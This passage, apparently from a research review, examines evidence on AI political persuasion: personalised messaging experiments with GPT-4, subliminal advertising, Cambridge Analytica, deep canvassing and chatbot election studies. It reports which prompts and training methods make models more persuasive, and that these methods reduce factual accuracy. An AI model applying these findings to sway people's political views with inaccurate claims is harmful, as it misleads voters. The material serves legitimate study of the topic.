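| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The tailored messages were no more persuasive on average than messages written without personal data, and on China and NATO they were significantly less persuasive. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points for the gain from tailoring, so the average difference could be due to chance, but a large benefit is unlikely. Giving GPT-4 more traits to tailor to didn't reliably help either. Messages tailored to the wrong traits were half as persuasive as messages written without personal data.

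Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who hears it. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or it may have reduced each group to its most common opinion and written messages that felt like stereotypes. They tested one model with one kind of prompt and expected that later models might do better.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools teach controversial topics. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, using a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's demographics and politics, or a six-turn conversation. In some conversations it argued directly, and in others it used *motivational interviewing*, a counselling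 technique in which the interviewer draws out a person's own reasons for change.

The researchers predicted that the generic message would be the weakest and motivational interviewing the strongest. Most of the approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect only differences of about 2 points or more between approaches, so they don't rule out a gain of half a point or one point from tailoring.

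Argyle and colleagues also had a language model summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence. The tailored and generic messages differed in presentation, but their main arguments overlapped heavily. The researchers wanted this overlap so they could separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of better arguments. But in the traffic example, all of the benefit came from changing the argument, so a test that mostly changed the presentation may have missed much of what tailoring could do.

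### Personal data in a conversation

The best-known result in favor of personalization comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate an assigned topic online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81 percent higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. For example, if half of participants would have moved towards a human opponent, about 64 percent would have moved towards GPT-4.

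Without the personal details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over human debaters. Even so, some of its 81 percent advantage with the details may have come from general debating skill. That estimate was also imprecise, with an interval from 26 to 161 percent. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a chatbot given personal details can beat people in a short debate than that the details caused it to win.

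A much larger set of experiments tested the value of the information itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, compared chatbots that had personal data with chatbots that didn't. They used three methods:

- They told the chatbot how strongly the participant agreed with a position beforehand, and gave it the participant's own explanation of why.
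- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, together with those participants' attitudes, explanations and nine demographic and political details.
- They trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would most persuade a person with a given profile, and the chatbot sent the reply with the highest score.

Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5 percent. None of the methods added more than 1 point, whereas telling the chatbot to emphasize facts and evidence added 2.3 points. Almost 77,000 people took part across the experiments, so the estimate is precise enough to show that the gain from personal data is probably real but very small.

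These figures measure what a profile adds to a conversation, not the value of adapting during it, because the chatbots without personal data could also read and answer whatever the participant wrote. If someone says in her first message that she worries about her commute, a chatbot can respond to that without a profile. A profile may add so little partly because people reveal the relevant facts themselves.

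Costello, Pennycook and Rand's debunking experiments don't show whether personalization made the chatbot more persuasive, because every chatbot that debated a participant's conspiracy theory was given that participant's reasons for believing it.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that participants in four studies rated advertisements matched to their personality as more persuasive. The paper estimates that better matching would lift the ratings of 2,490 people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of a five-point scale, and counts them as persuaded. Such ratings are weak evidence about how people vote. The experiments that compared attitudes after the message mostly found smaller gains or none.

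The choice of comparison also matters, because a targeted message will usually look good beside a random or badly matched one. On average in Hackenburg and Margetts' study, GPT-4's tailored messages were 1.7 points more persuasive than messages tailored to the wrong person, though this difference could be due to chance, and 1.4 points less persuasive than untailored messages. A persuader who can choose any message benefits from tailoring only if the tailored message beats the best untailored one.

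Neither of these differences explains the 70 percent gain that Tappin and colleagues found, because they measured attitudes and compared the targeted advertisements with the best single one. The most plausible explanation is that their model was trained on data from thousands of people showing how each advertisement affected different groups. With no such data, GPT-4 had to predict what would persuade someone from their traits alone. Knowing that someone is a 60-year-old Catholic helps a persuader much less than knowing how other 60-year-old Catholics recently responded to the same argument.

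However, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did train models on earlier conversations and still found a gain of less than 1 point. Personalization may matter less for a chatbot than for a video advertisement, because a chatbot that opens with a poor argument can try another a minute later. An advertisement can't change, so showing someone the wrong one wastes the opportunity.

Defenders of personalization can reply that we should ask when it works. Wittenberg made a similar point about her own study, telling MIT News that it is important to understand "not just whether microtargeting is effective, but also when". This is reasonable, because the traffic example shows that the gain depends on the audience and the messages, and one null result can't settle the matter for every issue. But the reply can excuse any failure unless defenders say beforehand where they expect tailoring to work. Argyle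 and colleagues suggest conditions where it might, such as hard-to-obtain information, repeated contact, or a personal bond between the persuader and the listener. They add that anyone who finds such an effect should explain why it appeared there and not with the more common methods.

### Practical limits for campaigns

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay list three practical limits on tailoring messages: poor data, the cost of delivery, and people's dislike of tailoring that feels intrusive.

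Poor data are a serious problem for campaigns. Rand told MIT News that a company selling goods through Facebook can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting. A campaign rarely learns whether an advertisement changed someone's opinion, and it never sees how an individual voted. It could run large survey experiments to find out, as Tappin and colleagues did, but the results may soon be out of date as public debate moves on.

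The cost of delivery matters most when the gain from tailoring is small. If tailoring makes a message 5 percent more effective, a campaign with a fixed budget should pay at most 5 percent more per person to deliver it, including the cost of the data. With a 70 percent gain, it could pay up to 70 percent more.

Dislike is probably the weakest of the three limits. Voters disapprove of microtargeting when researchers ask them about it, but they may not notice it in practice, and noticing may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings shown alongside advertisements tailored to people's personalities. The tailored advertisements were still more persuasive than those that weren't tailored to them.

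### Could chat histories supply better data?

A company whose chatbot remembers its users avoids most of these limits. It can already reach them, and they expect it to know things about them. It may also have much better data than a campaign. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have told it about a sick parent, a dispute with a landlord and a fear of losing their job. Their chat history may also show how they react to arguments, such as whether statistics convince them or make them suspicious. This is close to the information that Tappin and colleagues' model had and GPT-4 lacked.

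Access to a user's long chat history might not make a chatbot much more persuasive. Most of that history may concern recipes and spreadsheets, which reveal little about how to change someone's mind on immigration. Users also agree with a chatbot out of politeness, so their replies could mislead it about what persuades them. And Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues already gave their chatbots the person's current opinion and the reasons for it, arguably the most useful part of a long history, and this increased persuasion by less than a point.

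How much perfect data about each person would add depends on how much people differ in which arguments persuade them. Researchers can't observe this directly, because hearing one argument can change a person's opinion before they hear the next. If the best argument for each person is only slightly more persuasive than the best single argument for everyone, even a chatbot with perfect data would persuade few more people by choosing a different argument for each user. It might still be more persuasive for other reasons, for instance if users trusted it more because it remembered them.

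Researchers could test whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive by recruiting people who already use one and randomly deciding whether it can read their history. Both groups would talk with the same model, so any difference would come from the history. If memory added 3 points, the trial would need about a fiftieth as many participants as one designed to detect the 0.43 points that simpler profiles added. Recruitment would be the harder problem, since people with the most revealing histories may be the least willing to share them.

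## Past alarms about subliminal advertising and Cambridge Analytica

The fear that a persuader could use people's chat histories against them has precedents. In 2018 people feared this use of their Facebook likes, and in 1957 they feared messages too brief to see. The skeptics' sixth premise is that such alarms proved exaggerated, and these two cases mostly support it. How much we can learn about AI from them depends on what evidence people had when each alarm began.

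### The cinema experiment of 1957

The American journalist Vance Packard published *The Hidden Persuaders* in the spring of 1957. It described "motivational research", in which advertisers used interviews and psychological tests to look for wishes that shoppers would not admit or did not know they had. According to the fact-checking website Snopes, Packard did not use the term "subliminal advertising". But *The Subliminal* recounts that one of the researchers he profiled, James Vicary, had tried to measure shoppers' interest in products by how often they blinked.

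On September 12 of that year, Vicary told a press conference that he had flashed the slogans "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, every five seconds for six weeks. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* says each flash lasted three thousandths of a second, and Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* says one three-thousandth, either too short for viewers to read the words. Vicary claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 percent, as Appel recounts in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*.

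He also stood to profit from the claim. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* notes that he had called the press conference to announce a new firm, the Subliminal Projection Company, which would exploit the method. He published no study in a scientific journal and had no control group. If sales did rise, the cause could have been hot weather or the film, which was about a summer picnic.

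Officials took the claim seriously. In January 1958 Vicary demonstrated his method in Washington to members of Congress and of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. He flashed "Eat popcorn" during a television programme, and one senator said he wanted a hot dog. Congress passed none of the bills it considered on subliminal advertising, though Business Insider writes that the United States and Britain rushed through laws against it. Britain banned such messages from television by law in the 1960s, and the Commission declared them contrary to the public interest only in 1974. The European Union's AI Act now forbids AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm.

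According to Discover, Vicary told the trade magazine *Advertising Age* in 1962 that he had collected too little data to be meaningful. Skeptoid, a podcast, says he admitted that he had never run the test, and that he had earlier tried it under controlled conditions and found no rise in sales. Business Insider adds that the cinema's manager had never heard of him. These secondhand accounts disagree about what he confessed, but nobody has produced evidence that the increase was real.

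### What subliminal messages can do

In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published a trial of self-help tapes whose makers claimed that hidden messages in the recordings would improve memory or self-esteem. The researchers swapped the labels on half of the tapes, and neither the volunteers nor the staff who worked with them knew which tapes were mislabeled. After about a month, neither kind of tape had produced its advertised effect. Scores for both memory and self-esteem rose regardless of which tape people had used, and more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

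Charles Trappey pooled 23 studies of subliminal advertising and consumer choice in 1996 and found an average correlation of about 0.06. He called this negligible, which may be slightly too dismissive. In a choice between two equally popular products, a correlation of that size would mean that about 53 percent of people exposed to the message chose the advertised one, compared with 47 percent of people who weren't exposed. That difference would be valuable to an advertiser if it held up in a real cinema, but the studies varied in quality, and their average effect is far smaller than the rise in popcorn sales that Vicary had claimed.

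The best-known positive result is narrow. Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus (2006) repeatedly flashed the brand name of an iced tea for 23 milliseconds while participants did a computer task. Participants then chose between that brand and a mineral water. The flashes made thirsty people more likely to choose the iced tea but had no detectable effect on the rest. In a later study, some of the same researchers found that the method also failed with people who already drank the brand regularly.

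A subliminal brand name can nudge a thirsty person towards that brand if they choose within minutes and have no firm preference. It is hard to see how this would work on opinions, because a 23-millisecond flash is too short to convey an argument, such as one about taxes.

### How Cambridge Analytica obtained its data

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy, part of a British group called SCL, that advertised *psychographic targeting*. This means inferring people's personality traits from data about them and using those traits to decide who receives which message. In 2020 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO, gave Parliament its final account of the affair, having gone through 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. The Facebook data reached the firm in four steps:

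1. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users an app with a personality quiz, and about 300,000 people used it.
2. The app collected these people's likes. It also collected data about their Facebook friends, unless the friends had blocked such sharing. Facebook estimated that this covered up to 87 million people, or about 290 for each person who used the app.
3. Kogan used the quiz answers and likes to model personality, and then predicted the traits of friends who had never taken the quiz.
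4. In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell its results to SCL, which eventually received data on about 30 million American voters. The two companies matched people by name, date of birth and location to records that SCL already held.

A month before the sale, Facebook had refused Kogan's request for longer access, saying this would breach its terms. But Facebook left the app running for a grace period, and he kept harvesting data for commercial use.

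Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that the ICO fined Facebook £500,000 and that the US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine. The British authorities also disqualified Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, from being a company director for seven years. The abuse of personal data is therefore well established, and it would have been wrong even if it changed no votes.

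### What the firm promised and what its clients got

Much of the evidence for Cambridge Analytica's claimed power to persuade came from the firm itself. SCL claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this might be an exaggeration. The largest dataset in a September 2015 list of the firm's data, which it had bought from a commercial supplier, had about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people. The psychographic inventories had 10 data points on each of 30 million people.

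The ICO also found that the firm mostly used standard methods and free, widely available software. Its models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, some employees doubted the predictions and worried about their leaders' public claims.

At least one of Cambridge Analytica's clients was disappointed. The firm worked for Senator Ted Cruz in the 2016 Republican primaries and later for Donald Trump. *The New York Times* reported in March 2017 that, in an early test in Oklahoma, more than half of the voters the firm had identified as Cruz supporters preferred someone else. The Cruz campaign stopped using the firm's data after the South Carolina primary. The firm's executives admitted to the newspaper that they had not used psychographics for Trump.

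The ICO's findings are slightly less conclusive about the Trump campaign. The ICO recovered evidence suggesting that the firm had applied similar personality-based models to data from the Republican National Committee. It also suspected that some of Kogan's data had been used in the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish whether any particular piece of campaigning had used that data.

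The ICO was firmer about the British referendum on leaving the European Union. Kogan had sold data on American voters, so Cambridge Analytica could not have used it in Britain, and the firm did only limited work there, on the membership data of a small party. Some researchers have nevertheless repeated the popular account. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* states that Cambridge Analytica was involved in the official Leave campaign, but AggregateIQ, a Canadian contractor that had also worked for SCL, placed that campaign's Facebook advertisements.

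The ICO's account is limited evidence about persuasion. A former member of the parliamentary committee that received it complained in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that it answered a narrow set of questions. For example, it left out a Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting. The ICO was investigating how the firm handled data, so it did not measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind. Its account gives good reason to distrust the firm's boasts, but does not prove that the advertisements had no effect.

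### How much likes reveal about personality

The research behind the firm's claims was more credible than the firm itself. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted the traits of about 58,000 volunteers from their Facebook likes. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85 percent of the time. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a later study found that a computer judged a person's personality more accurately than coworkers did when it had 10 likes, and more accurately than close friends did when it had 70.

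These comparisons sound more alarming than the figures behind them, because coworkers are not very good at this. In the 2013 study, predicted extraversion had a correlation of about 0.40 with the score on a personality test. If both follow bell curves, the share of people whom the model puts on the correct side of the average is

½ + arcsin(0.40) ÷ π ≈ 63 percent.

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In the earlier traffic charge example, targeting beat the best single message only if the data put more than 60 percent of residents in the right group. At 63 percent, targeting would gain the city 2.58 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single message. A persuader could do better by contacting only people with extreme scores, for whom the predictions are more often right, but would leave out most of the electorate.

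### Advertisements matched to personality

In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues tested whether such predictions help sell things. In three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people on Facebook, they matched advertisements to people's extraversion or openness to experience (liking new ideas and activities). Matched advertisements got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

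In absolute numbers, the effect was small. The first experiment showed advertisements for a beauty retailer to more than 3 million British women. *One Facebook 'like' is all it takes to target adverts, academics find* reports that about 10,000 clicked and 390 bought something, and that matched advertisements produced 54 percent more sales than mismatched ones. If half of the women saw each kind, matching produced about 80 extra purchases from 1.5 million women. That may well be worth a retailer's money, since matched and mismatched advertisements cost about the same. But it is weak evidence about votes, because the women were not giving up a product they already preferred.

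Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that the design could not show that matching caused even these gains. Within the audience an advertiser selects, Facebook's software looks for the people most likely to respond to each advertisement instead of choosing at random, so different advertisements may reach different kinds of people. *The A-B Test Deception* calls this problem divergent delivery.

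Suppose that 1 in 1,000 keen shoppers and 1 in 10,000 other people buy after seeing an advertisement, whatever it says. The software happens to show the first advertisement to an audience that is 20 percent keen shoppers and the second to an audience that is 10 percent keen shoppers. Out of every 100,000 people, 28 buy after seeing the first and 19 after seeing the second. The first looks 47 percent more effective, although the two work equally well.

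Matz and her colleagues accepted that this can happen, but argued in *Reply to Eckles et al* that it was very unlikely to explain their pattern of results. They have a point, since a general tendency to find keen shoppers would not by itself favor the matching advertisement among both extraverts and introverts. But the software could still learn which extraverts respond to which advertisement, and outsiders cannot see how it chose who saw each one. Researchers have still not solved this problem. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (2025), by 31 researchers, warns that people who run experiments through advertising platforms may not be able to assume random assignment.

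### Personality-matched messages written by AI

For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write messages suited to particular traits, with prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". They then tested whether participants gave higher ratings to messages written for their own traits.

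Participants often preferred messages matched to their personality. Extraverts preferred the extraverted iPhone advertisement, and telling participants that an AI had written it for certain personalities made no detectable difference. But matching for agreeableness failed in every test, matching for conscientiousness worked for iPhones but not for sneakers, and matching had no clear effect in messages about exercise.

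Results also weakened as the tests became stricter. When the same people saw several iPhone advertisements, people one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted advertisement. When each person saw only one version, they still rated a matching advertisement as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on what they would pay for the phone or donate to a politician. The second design is closer to ordinary life, where people don't see the versions side by side.

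In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Almog Simchon and colleagues found that each standard deviation of mismatch in openness between a real Facebook political advertisement and its reader lowered ratings of persuasiveness by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.03 points for advertisements that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people high or low in openness, and 0.01 points, which was not statistically significant, for GPT-3's versions. AI made matched advertisements cheaper to produce, but in these studies matching had less effect when AI wrote them.

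Carrella and colleagues, who included most of the same team, found the matching effect again in their work on warnings, across three studies with real advertisements. Untargeted advertisements scored 0.15 to 0.22 points lower than targeted ones. This is a useful replication, though the participants came from the top and bottom 30 percent on openness, where matching should work best.

All of these political results are ratings of how persuasive people found the messages. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. Carrella and colleagues acknowledge the critics' reply that a correlation across people does not show that the higher-rated message persuades better. Research on charity appeals gives some support to the critics' doubt. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's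 emotional language or personality altered trust and empathy but did not consistently alter donations.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by AI with ones written by people. When both wrote for a particular personality type, participants chose the AI's advertisement 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When both used appeals meant for everyone, such as authority or popularity, participants chose the AI's 59 percent of the time. Because the study compared writers, it does not test whether matching an advertisement to personality works, but the AI's advantage appeared in the advertisements that were not matched.

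### Why the alarms spread

Vicary and Nix had reason to exaggerate because they were selling their techniques. Their critics also had reason to believe them, since the case against a company for manipulating voters is stronger if the manipulation worked. Critics can therefore repeat the company's sales claims as accusations. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype". After a close election, the losing side can also blame secret manipulation rather than conclude that it lost the argument.

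People also tend to think that messages influence others more than themselves, a tendency the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the *third-person effect* in 1983. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese forces dropped leaflets on Black American troops on Iwo Jima, telling them that this was a white man's war. The unit was withdrawn the next day, apparently because its white officers feared the leaflets would influence the soldiers, although Davison found no sign that they had.

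The same belief seems to drive worry about misinformation. In 2023, Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi found that the belief that others were more vulnerable to misinformation than oneself was the best predictor of how dangerous people thought it was. This belief can be partly right, since some people are easier to fool than others. But most people can't be harder to influence than the typical person, so the belief is a poor basis for estimating the danger.

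The psychologist Amy Orben describes a wider pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). A new technology spreads and people worry about it, especially on behalf of children. In 1941, for instance, an American pediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Politicians take up such worries and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch instead of building on research into earlier technologies, and before they reach a conclusion, the public's attention has moved to a newer technology.

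Skeptics can use Orben's cycle to explain why people would panic about AI even if it were harmless. But the cycle can occur whether or not a technology is harmful. One of her complaints is that research arrives too late to tell a real danger from an imagined one.

### Do past false alarms tell us about AI?

A record of false alarms is a reason to start out doubtful. Laplace's rule of succession is one simple way to turn that record into a probability. It adds one true and one false case to the count. If ten earlier alarms about mass persuasion were all false, the chance that the next one is true would be 1 in 12, or about 8 percent.

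That estimate depends on which alarms we count. Lists of panics tend to leave out fears that came true, because people stop calling them panics. Radio usually appears among the false alarms, yet David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated that one station's broadcasts caused about a tenth of the participation in the Rwandan genocide. The effects of NTV in Russia, described earlier, were also large. A fair list would include these cases and give a higher starting estimate.

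The record of past alarms matters less once there is direct evidence. Suppose someone gives a new alarm an 8 percent chance of being true, then sees trial results that are ten times as likely if the alarm is true as if it is false. The probability rises to about 47 percent. The factor of ten is invented, but the example shows why we cannot rely on the record alone. There was no such evidence for Vicary's claim, and little for Cambridge Analytica's.

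| | Subliminal advertising, 1957 | Psychographic targeting, 2018 | Conversational AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence when people raised the alarm | A seller's unpublished claim | Field experiments on clicks and purchases, with disputed random assignment | Randomized trials by several teams that measured attitudes |
| Demonstrated effect on political opinions | None | Little or none | Often several points straight after a conversation, much of it lost within months |
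| Demonstrated large effect on a real electorate | None | None | None |

AI differs from the earlier cases in the first two rows. Researchers with no product to sell have run many of the trials of AI persuasion, and these trials are good evidence that an AI system can change the minds of people who talk with it. They do not show that AI is always more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference between the two, though results varied widely between studies.

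In the last row, AI is no different from its predecessors. A skeptic can fairly say that the earlier alarms also predicted a technique's effect on a nation from its real or claimed effect on a few people. Companies that sell AI benefit from a reputation for powerful systems, as Cambridge Analytica did, so we should trust their claims about persuasion less than independent trials.

The comparison also depends on which use of AI people fear. An AI system that guesses someone's personality and writes an advertisement to match does what Cambridge Analytica sold, for less money, and the evidence for it is still mostly ratings and small effects. The larger effects come from conversations in which AI presents facts and arguments that people can see. Neither Vicary nor Nix sold anything like this, so their failures are weak evidence about whether such conversations persuade people.

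## Persuasion through conversation, with people and with AI

A driver might oppose her city's traffic charge because she thinks such charges don't work, can't afford it, or distrusts the city. A 30-second advertisement has room to answer only one of these objections, so it misses drivers who hold the others. Someone who talks with her can find out which objection she holds, answer it, and supply evidence when she asks. Conversation also holds attention, since people find a question harder to ignore than a poster.

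These advantages don't guarantee success. Working America's canvassers asked voters what mattered to them and talked about it, but changed almost no votes in general elections. The best-known exception is a longer, more personal method called *deep canvassing*.

### Deep canvassing

A deep canvasser asks about a voter's views without judging them and tells a story about someone affected by the issue. The canvasser then invites the voter to share a related experience, such as being treated badly for being different. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the method in South Florida for *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Fifty-six canvassers spoke with 501 voters for about ten minutes each, either about transgender people or, for comparison, about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice by more than the average fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people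 between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still there three months later. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, even among voters who then heard arguments against it.

Kalla and Broockman compared stories with arguments in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), which reports three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. Arguments alone did not change attitudes towards unauthorized immigrants. Otherwise identical conversations in which canvasser and voter also exchanged stories moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. Two experiments on attitudes to transgender people found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations. If answers on a 0-100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.08 is 2.4 points. The effects of deep canvassing are therefore small, and they are an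 exception to minimal effects mainly because they last.

Many people who use the method credit its patient listening. Erik Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and a colleague tested this in *Listen for a change?* (2025) by varying how well persuaders listened during video conversations about immigration. High-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make the conversations more persuasive. Because arguments alone also failed to persuade, this suggests that the stories account for most of the method's effect.

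### Chatbots in three elections

Lin and colleagues ran experiments that used chatbots in place of canvassers. Before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,000 people picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate and explained why in writing. A chatbot that was given their answers and could search the internet then argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of conversation. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 people before Canada's 2025 election and 2,118 people before Poland's presidential election. In these two experiments, they also varied how the chatbots argued, for example by telling some not to use facts.

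As described earlier, Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris on a 0-100 scale, and conversations arguing for opposing sides left people in Canada and Poland about 10 points apart. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, writes that chatbots often outperform television advertisements. The size of that advantage depends on which participants are counted. A 4-point shift is about three times the 1.2 points that Coppock and colleagues measured for a presidential advertisement, but it comes from people who opposed Harris and so had the most room to move. Across all American participants, conversations arguing for opposing sides left people 2.9 points apart, or about 1.5 points per conversation, barely more than the effect of an advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the effect was about 5 points per conversation.

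Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported one candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots given the standard instructions.

| Candidate | Gap in the share who would vote for the candidate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris (United States) | 3.1 points | 1.8 to 4.4 |
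| Donald Trump (United States) | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

On this measure, the American chatbots did somewhat better than advertisements. In a race between two very famous candidates, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation favoring her, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one favoring him. The average advertisement in Coppock and colleagues' study had an effect of 0.7 points.

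In one of the Canadian comparisons, intended votes for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after conversations with the standard chatbot, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot had to argue without facts or evidence.

The American chatbots also increased how likely their own side's supporters said they were to vote, by 2.4 points on a 0-100 scale for Harris supporters and 2.6 for Trump supporters. They had no detectable effect on turnout intentions among the other side's supporters. So the same kind of conversation seemed to persuade opponents and mobilize supporters. In Canada, the chatbots did not raise turnout intentions overall.

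### Bigger models, better training and better instructions

For their 2025 study on the levers of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 people in Britain to discuss 707 political positions with 19 language models. They wanted to know what makes one AI system more persuasive than another. The candidates included scale (how much computing power developers used to train the model on text), *post-training* (further training that shapes how the finished model behaves), and the *prompt* (the instructions the model receives before a conversation).

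| Change to the AI system | Gain in persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, in freely available models | 2.3 |
| The same method in leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |

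The figures for computing power come from a line fitted to all the models, and the relationship was weak among the commercial ones. Even so, a single update to GPT-4o's post-training increased its persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in scale was predicted to. Post-training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and prompting up to 27 percent. Personal data added less than half a point.

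The method of choosing among replies used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a free model that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not stop small groups from using persuasive AI.

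Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversation with a written message. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Conversation was thus about 50% more persuasive, although some of the difference may be because a conversation lasts longer and contains more text.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message. The two results may not conflict, because if interaction had been 50 percent more persuasive in Argyle's experiments, the difference would have been only 1 to 2 points, too small for the researchers to detect reliably.

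### Why the number of claims matters

The 2025 study tested eight prompts based on different theories of persuasion. When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved people by 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, the best result of the eight. A prompt to use deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

This seems to contradict Kalla and Broockman, who found that arguments alone had no effect but stories did. However, deep canvassing mostly targets prejudice towards a group, while the chatbots argued about hundreds of policies. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to tell stories about unless it invents them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may see AI as less empathic, and that their result shows only how well current models carry out these strategies. The canvassers in 2020 also had only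 a few minutes at a door and could not recall twenty relevant statistics.

The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call *information density*. Prompts that produced more of these claims were usually more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

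More claims also meant more errors. Across all the models, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but with the facts prompt GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their results that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. They also estimated that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

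The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the method works. When the researchers told one model to make up information, the share of its claims that were false rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

If AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, it should persuade better than even people who argue for a living, because nobody can type that fast. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people chat by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinions on British policy issues, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

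| Human persuaders | Preparation and experience | Persuasion effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, and practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
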